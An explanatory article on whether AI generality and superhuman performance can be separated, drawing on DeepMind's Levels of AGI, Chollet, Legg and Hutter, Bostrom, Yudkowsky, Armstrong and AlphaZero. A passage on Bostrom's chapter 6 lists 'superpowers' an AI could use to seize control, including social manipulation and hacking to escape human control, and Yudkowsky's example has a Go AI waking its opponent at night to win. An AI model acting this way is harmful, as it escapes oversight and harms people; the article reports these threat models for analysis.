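# Whether generality and superhuman performance in AI can be separated

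## What "general" and "superhuman" mean

The generality of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the range of tasks it can do. Its performance is how well it does a given task, and that performance is superhuman when it is better than that of the best humans. A chess program plays chess better than any person but does nothing else. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, will attempt a legal summary, a recipe or a piece of code, but the quality varies.

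The distinction matters most in the debate over superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such a system must be both general and superhuman. If the two properties can be separated, a company might build a system that designs drugs better than any chemist but can do little else. Otherwise, pursuing one would tend to produce the other, even if the company didn't want it. Whether they can be separated depends partly on facts about AI systems and partly on what "general" and "superhuman" mean, which is less settled than it seems.

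### The Levels of AGI table

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Its purpose is to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. The paper's table has six rows for performance and two columns for generality: "narrow", meaning a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general", meaning a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

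| Level of performance | Narrow | General (as of 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri, Apple's voice assistant | None |
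| 3: Expert (at least the 90th percentile) | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4: Exceptional (at least the 99th percentile) | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5: Superhuman (better than all humans) | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish | None; this cell is superintelligence |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is in the bottom row, superhuman, because it does this better than the world's top scientists. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the placings are approximate. They put AlphaGo one row short of superhuman, while *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with their paper, calls it superhuman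 in its domain.

The entries for language models date from September 2023, when Morris and colleagues judged the best models to be Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. A system's general rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so they rated the models Emerging overall. The mathematics rating in particular is now out of date. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, among the achievements of more recent AI. Yet they still describe current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)" to count as AGI, by which they mean the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

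Under the table's definition of generality, a system's breadth depends on the level of performance required. Suppose a system is tested on 100 tasks and reaches the 60th percentile of skilled adults in 75 of them, the 95th in another five, and fails the rest. Its breadth is 80 tasks at the Competent threshold but only five at the Expert threshold. If further training raises every score a little, its breadth at any fixed threshold may also grow, even though the system has taken up no new kind of work. Some of the apparent link between generality and performance therefore comes from how generality is defined.

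Morris and colleagues also do not specify which tasks should define generality, what share of them a system must master, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be required. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, because individual people also fail at some tasks.

### Degrees of generality

Two columns are a coarse measure of breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone who wants to forecast a system's impact needs to know how narrow or how general it is. They propose a ladder:

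- G.0: no ability in any domain
- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game, with no carry-over even to close relatives
- G.2: a family of related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that call on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: all of them

They place AlphaGo at G.1. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, which fits their description of G.2. Levels of AGI puts both programs in the "narrow" column of its table. The ladder distinguishes degrees of generality more finely, but its upper rungs require an agent to "operate successfully" across domains without setting a standard for success, so a mediocre generalist and a brilliant one could be placed on the same rung.

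Both schemes measure breadth by what humans do. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake because humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for their survival. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. They argue that he is good at chess only compared with other people, since it is not hard to write a program that plays far better. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these. They have a point about the word "general", but the tasks people care about are a sensible yardstick for judging what AI could do to or for people.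 "General" can mean broad by that yardstick without implying that humans can do everything.

### Doing a task and learning to do it

The word "can" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a system is able to do a task now, or that it could learn to. Definitions of AGI use both senses. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which concerns tasks they can already do. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan instead describes a system that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human".

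Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, comes down firmly on the side of learning. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over some range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the measure is an average of these contributions, weighted by how much each task matters. Skill is the level the system reaches after training. Generalisation difficulty is high when the test demands behaviour far from anything that would have sufficed in training. Priors are the part of the solution that the system contained before training began, and experience is the relevant new information it received along the way. Of two systems that reach the same skill, the more intelligent is the one that needed less.

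The denominator is there because developers can, in Chollet's word, "buy" skill. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, they can make a system perform very well on a chosen task without learning how it would handle a different one. A program that starts with everything it needs for a task scores close to zero on Chollet's measure for that task, however well it performs.

Chollet also explains why people so readily infer broad ability from skill at one task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it very well must have used a general ability to learn, which would have served for many other pursuits. The inference is fairly safe for people, but it fails for a machine that acquired its skill in another way.

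Chollet also grades the ability to handle novelty. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, as when an image classifier sorts unfamiliar photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations the developers did not foresee. The standard example is making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had got beyond local generalisation.

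A system that learns slowly, from enormous quantities of data, may still become superhuman at many tasks, and its effects on the world will depend on those skills regardless of how efficiently it learned them. Breadth can mean the range of tasks a system can already do or the range it could learn to do, and a system may have much of one and little of the other.

### One number for intelligence

It is tempting to fold breadth and performance into a single score. The most ambitious attempt is the formula for "universal intelligence" that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, put forward:

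$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes the history of everything the agent has observed, done and received as reward, and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal, so a game, a puzzle or an exam can each be an environment.
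- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.
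- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its results everywhere.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter chose to give simpler ones more weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the score as a definition of intelligence and leave practical tests for later.

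Legg and Hutter's measure does allow some comparisons. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, earns a high reward in the chess environment and very little anywhere else, and the measure gives chess a small weight because it is complex. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a very crude learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, picks the action that looks best 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The learner would lose every game of chess against Deep Blue, but it can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment.

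The formula therefore gives credit for breadth, but a score doesn't show which tasks it came from. Suppose four tasks have equal weight, and on each one 100 points means play beyond any human and 25 means a beginner's level. A system that scores 100, 0, 0 and 0 is a superhuman specialist, and one that scores 25 on all four is a weak generalist, yet both average 25. Changing the weight of the specialist's one good task separates the two, but the ranking then depends on the weight chosen. The specialist wins by 70 to 25 if that task has 70 per cent of the weight, and loses by 10 to 25 if it has 10 per cent.

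Real systems have this kind of uneven record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the capabilities of general-purpose AI "jagged" and warns that a single metric describes them poorly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a scoring scheme that placed the language model GPT-4 at 27 per cent of the way to AGI and its successor GPT-5 at 57 per cent. The scheme also found critical weaknesses in basic abilities such as long-term memory, which the totals do not show.

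*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a system on ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting the percentage of people it beats on each. This profile keeps information that an average would lose. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, a much easier standard than the skilled adults in the Levels of AGI table. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard, reserving the word "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. "Better than humans" can refer to any of these standards, so a claim that a system is superhuman is hard to assess without knowing which one is meant.

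Whether a single system is both general and superhuman can also depend on what the tester counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the two. By that rule, a language model that can call a chess engine plays superhuman chess, though it may not without the engine.

### Three questions

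Arguments about whether generality and superhuman performance go together often run three questions into one.

1. Can a system be superhuman without being general? A single example is enough for a yes.
2. Can a system be general without being superhuman? Again one example is enough, once it is clear how broad, and at what level of performance, a system has to be.
3. Does raising one tend to raise the other? Here examples settle little, because the question is about what usually happens when developers improve a system.

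On the four tasks, scores of 100, 0, 0, 0 illustrate a yes to the first question, and scores of 25, 25, 25, 25 illustrate a yes to the second. The third question is what happens to the other three scores when developers train a system on one task. They may rise, which researchers call transfer, stay the same, or fall. The third question also covers whether training on many tasks makes a system better or worse at each. Answering yes to the first two questions doesn't settle the third, just as the existence of tall people who weigh little doesn't rule out a strong link between height and weight.

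Generality and superhuman performance are separable in principle if a system could have one without the other. They are separable in practice if developers can raise one without the other at acceptable cost and have reason to. A working superhuman specialist shows that the two are separable in principle, but developers might still rarely separate them. A drug company, for example, might be able to build a superhuman chemist with no other skills but find it cheaper to adapt a general-purpose model that also writes code and drafts emails.

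*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) presents a claim of similar form, the orthogonality thesis, which says that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so even a brilliant one could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Because the thesis is about intelligence and goals, it could be true whether or not generality and performance can be separated.

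## What Bostrom, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute wrote

Two small organisations produced much of the early writing on superintelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at Oxford University, which Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in California that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote that a machine could be brilliant at one task and useless at most others. But they also thought that brilliance at one task, AI research, could lead to brilliance at the others. Neither treated intelligence as a single quantity, though critics have accused Bostrom in particular of doing so, a view that might imply that a machine far ahead of people in one field would be ahead in all of them.

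### Bostrom's definition

The definition of superintelligence in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) requires both breadth and superhuman performance, across "virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" is needed because no machine can beat a careful human at tic-tac-toe, which always ends in a draw when both sides play correctly. Bostrom's short 2009 essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, used a stricter definition, a general intelligence that far outperforms "the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain".

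Bostrom defines general intelligence as "common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason, and plan" across a wide range of domains. This includes the ability to learn new tasks as well as do familiar ones.

Bostrom accepts that generality and superhuman performance can be separated. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), he observes that bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators are better at arithmetic and chess programs are better at chess. He expects software to overtake people at more and more such tasks, but says "additional profound issues" arise only with machines general enough to replace people across the board. In a joint paper, Bostrom and Yudkowsky report that nearly all AI professionals agree that AI falls short of humans in some critical sense, despite its victories in chess and other specific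 domains.

Bostrom also attributes much of high performance to specialisation. People with congenital amusia can't recognise simple tunes but are normal in most other respects. He concludes from such cases that ordinary human talents depend on specialised brain circuits as well as on general intelligence. Other minds could then have talents that no human has, without more computing power than a brain. People see effortlessly because they have dedicated machinery for vision, but they have none for engineering, programming or business strategy, and must use what Bostrom calls "clunky general-purpose cognition". An artificial mind could have dedicated machinery for all three. Part of the skill of such a superintelligence would come from its specialised parts, and it would be broad because it had many of them.

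### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. His example is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with so many people that 700,000 Newtons or Einsteins would be alive at once if one person in 10 billion had such ability. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", with a gap at least as large as that between people and chimpanzees.

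Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) differ in their direct reach, his term for the problems each can solve as it is. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that must happen in order. A collective does best when it can split the work into parts, or when a problem needs many perspectives. Quality matters for problems that can't be solved in pieces. Bostrom doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could match *In Search of Lost Time*, which a single genius wrote.

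The different forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, however, because each could in time develop the technology to create the others and so do whatever the others can do. Bostrom says present-day humans also have this indirect reach, if they can eventually build some form of superintelligence.

That makes indirect reach a very inclusive notion. A village of farmers has the same indirect reach as a superintelligent engineer if the farmers' descendants would eventually be able to do what the engineer can. The difference is how long it takes, and Bostrom adds that any form of superintelligence could create the other two faster than humans could create any of them. Equal indirect reach therefore does not make generality and performance inseparable. The question becomes how quickly, and with how much effort, a system that is strong in one skill could acquire another.

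The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) calls Bostrom's conclusion odd. He points out that processors have become much faster, but that AI improved because of better theories and algorithms and greater computing capacity, not because of speed in itself. This is a good objection to the view that speed turns into quality by itself, but Bostrom claims that a very fast mind could do the research that leads to better theories. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critical review of the book, calculates that a mind running a million times faster than a human one could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI concedes that such a mind might still have to wait for the outside world, for example while somebody builds a particle accelerator needed for a discovery.

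Even if an AI system stays limited, its developers' knowledge can also carry over to more general systems. Bostrom uses "oracle" for a system that only answers questions. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, he counts the pocket calculator as a narrow oracle that is already superintelligent. He also thinks that anyone able to build a good oracle could probably build a generally capable AI.

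### The seed AI and the six superpowers

Bostrom argues that a narrow system can become a broad one through a "seed AI", an AI that can improve its own design. At first the improvements might come from trial and error or from its programmers. Later the system would have to understand its own workings well enough to devise new algorithms. Bostrom writes that it might reach that point by becoming generally intelligent across many domains, or by crossing a threshold in one especially relevant domain, such as computer science or mathematics.

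Bostrom imagines a system that is below human level in most respects but has "a domain-specific talent for coding and AI research". It designs a better version of itself, which designs a still better one, and under some conditions this continues until the result is superintelligent. He expects early AI systems to have very different strengths and weaknesses from people, and thinks they could eventually overcome any initial weakness. He also warns that attempts to build a general AI might fail almost completely until the last missing component is in place. If so, tests of how many things a system can do would give little warning.

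Chapter 6 of the book applies the idea to skills that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary of that chapter, lists six "cognitive superpowers".

| Superpower | What it would be useful for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving the system's own intelligence |
| Strategising | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
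| Social manipulation | Winning support, influencing decisions, escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure, or escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Making money |

A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. This standard is relative, so a system far ahead at hacking would lose the superpower if its rivals' defences and tools caught up, even if its own hacking had not got worse.

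The list treats the six skills as distinct, and an AI might have some and not others. Intelligence amplification is special because it can produce the other five. Bostrom writes in the book that "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach", as quoted in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies – Chapter 6* (2020), a reader's blog summary. The reading group gives the example of an AI that uses strong AI research skills to build its own social skills.

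Suppose an AI is excellent at designing learning systems but poor at persuading people. It could collect records of successful and unsuccessful persuasion, train a new component on them, test versions of it and keep those that worked. It would need data, computing power and a way to tell good results from bad. Talent for research would reduce how much it needed of each, but perhaps not to nothing. An AI with no contact with people might struggle to learn what persuades them. So the claim that one skill can produce the others is more plausible for skills that a system can practise and check on its own, such as programming, than for those that depend on slow or scarce feedback from the world.

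### One scale or many

Bostrom warns against summing up a machine with one number. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he writes that if we learned a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult, because it could be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that answer IQ questions with superhuman efficiency and do little else. As with Chollet's point about chess, a high score need not imply the same abilities in a machine as in a person.

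A note in the book suggests instead representing ability as "a hypersurface in a multidimensional space". If tasks varied in only two ways, this would be a landscape in which each location is a type of task and the height of the ground is how well the system does it. A chess program would be a single tall spike on a plain, and a mediocre generalist would be a low plateau. A hypersurface extends the landscape to more dimensions.

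Other passages treat intelligence as a single scale. In the first chapter Bostrom compares AI progress to a train that is likely to "swoosh right by" a stop called Humanville Station. Later he graphs "system capability" against time. The curve crosses a human baseline, then a level equal to all of humanity combined, and then reaches "strong superintelligence".

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to this picture because a system's place on the line would depend on how much each type of task counts. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains, subhuman in others, and prone to surprising errors even where it is strong. There may never be a moment when such a system is at human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom's failure to use "intelligence" consistently "fatally undermines" the core argument of *Superintelligence*.

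MIRI replies that the single line is a simplification and that Bostrom labels his equations as illustrations. That is a fair defence of the claim about self-improvement, which could be true of a system with very uneven abilities, but it is less convincing for claims about timing. In the chapter with the graph, Bostrom asks how long a machine will take to get from human level to superintelligence. To answer that, one needs to know when the machine has reached human level, and for an uneven system that depends on which tasks one counts.

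### Yudkowsky on general intelligence

Yudkowsky set out his view of generality in an essay for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He notes that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside. He uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets people learn such a variety of things that evolution never prepared them for. Chimpanzees have much less of it, though their brains are about a third the size of ours and they share most of our DNA.

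On this definition, an artificial general intelligence need not be at human level. Besides the ability to learn, people have inherited specialized machinery for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another. A machine might lack all of that and still learn a very wide range of subjects, though less well than a person, which would make it unlike any mind we have met. Yudkowsky therefore advises against using "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms. An AGI could also be better than people at some tasks. If it could rewrite its own code, it might give itself dedicated machinery for programming, whereas human programmers rely on brains that evolved for life on the savannah.

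General intelligence does not mean the ability to do everything, and a tiny specialized program can beat a superintelligence at a problem chosen to suit it. For example, cryptographers use hash functions, which turn a piece of text into a code that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Someone could pick a long random text, compute its code, and write a trivial program that contains the text. That program could output the text that produced the code, while any general intelligence that could fit in the universe might fail to find it. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a mistake to conclude from this that generality is an illusion, since people can still learn far more than chimpanzees can.

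Yudkowsky also distinguishes general intelligence from the general factor, or *g*, that psychologists find in human test scores. Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. In Yudkowsky's example, French marks had a correlation of 0.67 with English marks, and 0.88 with a single score inferred from all the subjects together. The general factor describes how people differ from one another, whereas Yudkowsky wants to know what people have in common that chimpanzees lack. He compares this to the invention of the aeroplane, whose inventors needed to know how birds stay up at all and would have learned little from a "Fly-Q" that ranked pigeons by flying ability. So AI systems could be general in his sense even if their test scores showed no general factor.

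Yudkowsky's main evidence for a common core is that humans outdo chimpanzees at so many things. Humans can land probes on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem, though evolution selected for neither ability. He infers that very different activities share underlying problems, and that getting better at those problems improves performance across all the activities. For example, steering a ship, working metal and fighting with a spear all require a person to correct movements in real time, which is a job for the cerebellum. An ancient Greek, who didn't know this about the brain, would have seen little in common between them. Yudkowsky expects that more such knowledge would reveal more common ground, and concludes that we should already assume more of it than we can see.

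The comparison is suggestive, but it is only one case and has another possible explanation. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, a participant asks why human success should be credited to general intelligence, when people are also uniquely good at storing and passing on what they learn. If that is the main difference, an AI might gain more from better access to accumulated knowledge than from better general intelligence. The comparison also doesn't show that a machine has to solve these problems in the human way. Brains had to use one set of circuits for ships, anvils and spears because there was no time for separate ones to evolve, but engineers may have time to build a separate system for each if they think it worth the money.

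### Blue cars, red cars and tic-tac-toe

Yudkowsky imagines someone proposing to make AI safe by building a system that knows how to do good things but not bad things. He compares this to asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Both tasks need the same abilities, so a system that can do one would need very little change to do the other. Its developers would have to add something specifically to prevent it from driving red cars, and if that addition failed, the system would drive both.

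Yudkowsky argues that tasks that look different may be as similar underneath as driving a red car and driving a blue one. In his example, someone doesn't believe in "general car-driving intelligence" because red and blue cars look different and a specialised blue-car system would surely be more efficient. Yudkowsky replies that to drive any blue car on any road, a system has to cope with a range of situations that nobody can list in advance, and driving red cars involves the same range. The objection is absurd in this case because everyone can see how similar the tasks are.

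Yudkowsky then gives an absurd claim at the opposite extreme, that no machine can play tic-tac-toe without an algorithm deep enough to do anything a human can, so even a tic-tac-toe program would be dangerous. He notes that superhuman Go turned out not to need general AI either, contrary to some serious predictions.

The serious disagreements are about cases between these extremes. One is whether an AI could be a superhuman engineer and yet understand little about human psychology. Another is whether a system that only makes predictions, or only draws up plans for people to carry out, is far from one that acts on its own. Yudkowsky describes all of them as disputes about distance, meaning how much a natural design for a system that can do one thing would have to change before it could do another. People who expect the important problems to share many parts, or who think a general method is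 usually the best way to attack a problem, will think the distance is short, while people who expect a purpose-built algorithm to do better will think it is long.

How close two skills are is a more useful question than whether intelligence is one thing or many, because the answer can differ from pair to pair. Programming may be close to mathematics and far from persuasion. The distance also depends on how the system is built. A hand-written chess program contains nothing that would help it read a contract, but a system that learned to write legal summaries has probably learned most of what it needs to write business letters.

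Yudkowsky's other example shows why generality could matter even for a narrow goal: it opens up ways to reach the goal that greater skill at the task would not. AlphaGo tries to win using only legal Go moves. A general AI with the same goal might work out that its opponent is a person, that people play worse when tired, and that a phone call in the middle of the night would spoil the opponent's sleep. To find that plan, the system has to understand Go, people, sleep and telephones well enough to connect them. A collection of separate experts on the four subjects might never come up with it.

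### Doubts from within FHI

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the discussion site LessWrong, the FHI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that his colleagues might be overestimating the chances of a general AI. He wrote that researchers had expected general intelligence since the field began in the 1950s but had kept getting narrow successes. Computers had won at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence, and cars could drive themselves on busy roads but do little else. This argument is weaker now, because the examples predate large language models, which attempt a huge range of tasks. He also made a second argument, which does not depend on the record up to 2014.

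Armstrong questions the assumption that a good way to succeed in a particular field is to build a general intelligence and let it specialise. He suggests that it might be very hard to make one system that performs well in many fields, and that a generalist might be far worse than a specialist. Mathematicians have proved that no system can do well in every possible environment (the "no free lunch" theorems). Armstrong finds these theorems uninteresting in themselves, because nobody needs a system that can do that, but he wonders whether something similar might hold for the environments people care about.

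He illustrates the possibility with a model in which a system has three kinds of intelligence, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. The system's power is the product of the three scores, so a very low score on any of them is a serious handicap. He assumes that the first three profiles in this table take equal effort to build.

| Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|
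| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
| 21, 21, 5 (a social and a spatial specialist, badly combined) | 2,205 |

The lopsided system is the most powerful of the three, even though multiplying the scores favours balance. The last row addresses the obvious reply that developers could get a generalist by combining specialists. If a social specialist (100, 5, 5) and a spatial one (5, 100, 5) combined perfectly, the result would score 100, 100 and 5, for a power of 50,000. Armstrong supposes that they interfere with each other and score 21, 21 and 5, which makes the pair weaker than either specialist alone.

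Specialists could win in the model, but this result comes from its assumptions about how much effort each system takes to build. If the same effort produced a balanced system with 14 on each scale, its power would be 2,744 and the generalist would win. Armstrong gives no measurements, but he offers some reasons why specialists might take less effort. For example, adding spatial ability to a mind built for social life might upset a delicate balance, or self-improvement might be easier in narrow domains.

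Wei Dai, a contributor to the site, objected that humans had specialised in hundreds of fields, including chemical engineering and programming, before evolution produced any animal with an instinct for them. He asked why, if specialists were so much easier to make, none had filled those niches. Armstrong replied that a minimum of understanding and planning may achieve a lot, which is compatible with human success and leaves open how much a machine would gain from being more general.

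Armstrong still thought general intelligence was possible and most worth worrying about. But he suggested, based on his model, that the most dangerous AI might have only "a bare minimum amount of general intelligence" and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow field. A commenter added that a purely narrow tool becomes such a system as soon as a person uses it, because the person supplies the general intelligence. Armstrong's FHI colleague Eric Drexler was more hopeful about specialisation and proposed getting broad capability from many limited systems.

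### From one skill to the rest

The texts give two reasons to expect a system that excels at one thing to become good at others. The first is that skills share underlying problems, so improving one improves related ones, as in the example of the red and blue cars. The second is that a system good enough at AI research could build the skills it lacks, one after another. Yudkowsky notes that this second route would work even if skills had no common core. An AI with a special talent for programming might add the equivalent of a new brain region whenever it needed one, which humans can't do when they take up a new profession.

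Evidence against one of these reasons may not count against the other. If training a model on mathematics did not improve its understanding of psychology, that would be evidence against a common core, but an automated researcher might still be able to build a good psychology module. Armstrong's doubts apply to both reasons. He argues that separate modules may be hard to connect, and that general programming ability may not be possible without a general understanding of the problems to be solved. If he is right about programming, a system could not build skills in unfamiliar fields until it was already fairly general.

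The philosopher David Chalmers has put the argument in a form that avoids the word "intelligence", and MIRI finds it more plausible than Bostrom's. Chalmers argues that people can create systems that program better than people do, and that those systems can create even better programmers. He adds that "programming ability will correlate with increases in various specific reasoning abilities". If so, those other abilities should rise as well, unless something prevents it. Without this added premise, repeated self-improvement might produce a system that is extraordinary only at programming.

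Bostrom's and MIRI's arguments imply that generality and superhuman performance are separable in principle, and existing machines already have one without the other. But a system that can substantially improve itself is likely to end up with both, because it can use the skills it has to obtain the ones it lacks. This is a forecast about what such a system could and would do, not a consequence of the definition of intelligence.

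MIRI treats the forecast as open to question. The issues it considers central include whether a system that improved at programming would also improve its knowledge of physics or psychology, or whether those abilities would "lag far behind", and whether the whole process would take decades, months or hours. MIRI also expects even a general AI to specialise. Bostrom's analysis implies that a self-improving system would, other things being equal, learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting, because engineering is useful for almost any goal.

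## Chess and Go: superhuman play without general ability

Programs that play board games are the clearest examples of machines that are superhuman but not general. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. General-purpose language models have broader abilities, but the best one that Princeton researchers tested in October 2026 played chess worse than a typical human master.

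### How the programs choose a move

A program like Deep Blue looks ahead by trying each legal move, then each possible reply, then each answer to that reply. It can't follow most lines to the end of the game, so at some depth it stops and gives the position a score. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. Suppose move A leads to a position worth +3 or to one worth −5, depending on the reply. The opponent will choose the −5, so a move that guarantees +1 is better. If the program has already found the +1 move, it can drop move A as soon as it finds the −5 reply. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, greatly reduces the number of positions the program has to search.

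The scores came from human knowledge. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how Stockfish, a leading chess program, did it at the time, and note that Deep Blue's design was very similar. The score of a position $s$ was a weighted sum

$$v(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots$$

in which each $\phi$ measures a feature that experts consider important, such as extra pieces, freedom of movement or the safety of the king, and each $w$ is the weight of that feature. If an extra pawn counts for 1 and each extra available move for 0.1, a player who is a pawn up but has five fewer moves is ahead by 0.5. None of this knowledge is any use in another game.

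The approach failed for Go because nobody could find good rules for scoring a position. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo learned from databases of games instead, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero extended self-play to chess and shogi.

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$, where +1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. A search then explores continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. The search produces its own set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, based on how often it tried each move. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way, and the rules give the final result, $z$. Training then adjusts the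 network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}$$

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term shrinks when the forecast gets closer to the actual result, and the second when the network's move probabilities get closer to those of the search. Because the search has looked ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guess. Copying them improves the guess, which makes the next search better still.

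The trained network also makes the search far more selective. In chess AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million.

### One method, three players

Silver and colleagues started each network from random play and gave it no human games to learn from. Each network then played a 100-game match against a leading program in its game.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Games of self-play | Training time |
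|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 | 21 million | 34 hours |

The short training times depended on 5,000 specialised chips that generated the games.

Silver and colleagues used the same AlphaZero algorithm and the same type of network for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* concludes that AlphaZero was the first program to show that "it is possible to be general *and* strong", which is true of the learning method but not of any player it produced. The networks also have different inputs and outputs. The chess network chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, the shogi network among 11,259 and the Go network among 362, so the chess network cannot receive a Go position or place a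 stone. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ladder, the method belongs on the rung for families of related tasks, but each trained player belongs one rung lower, with AlphaGo.

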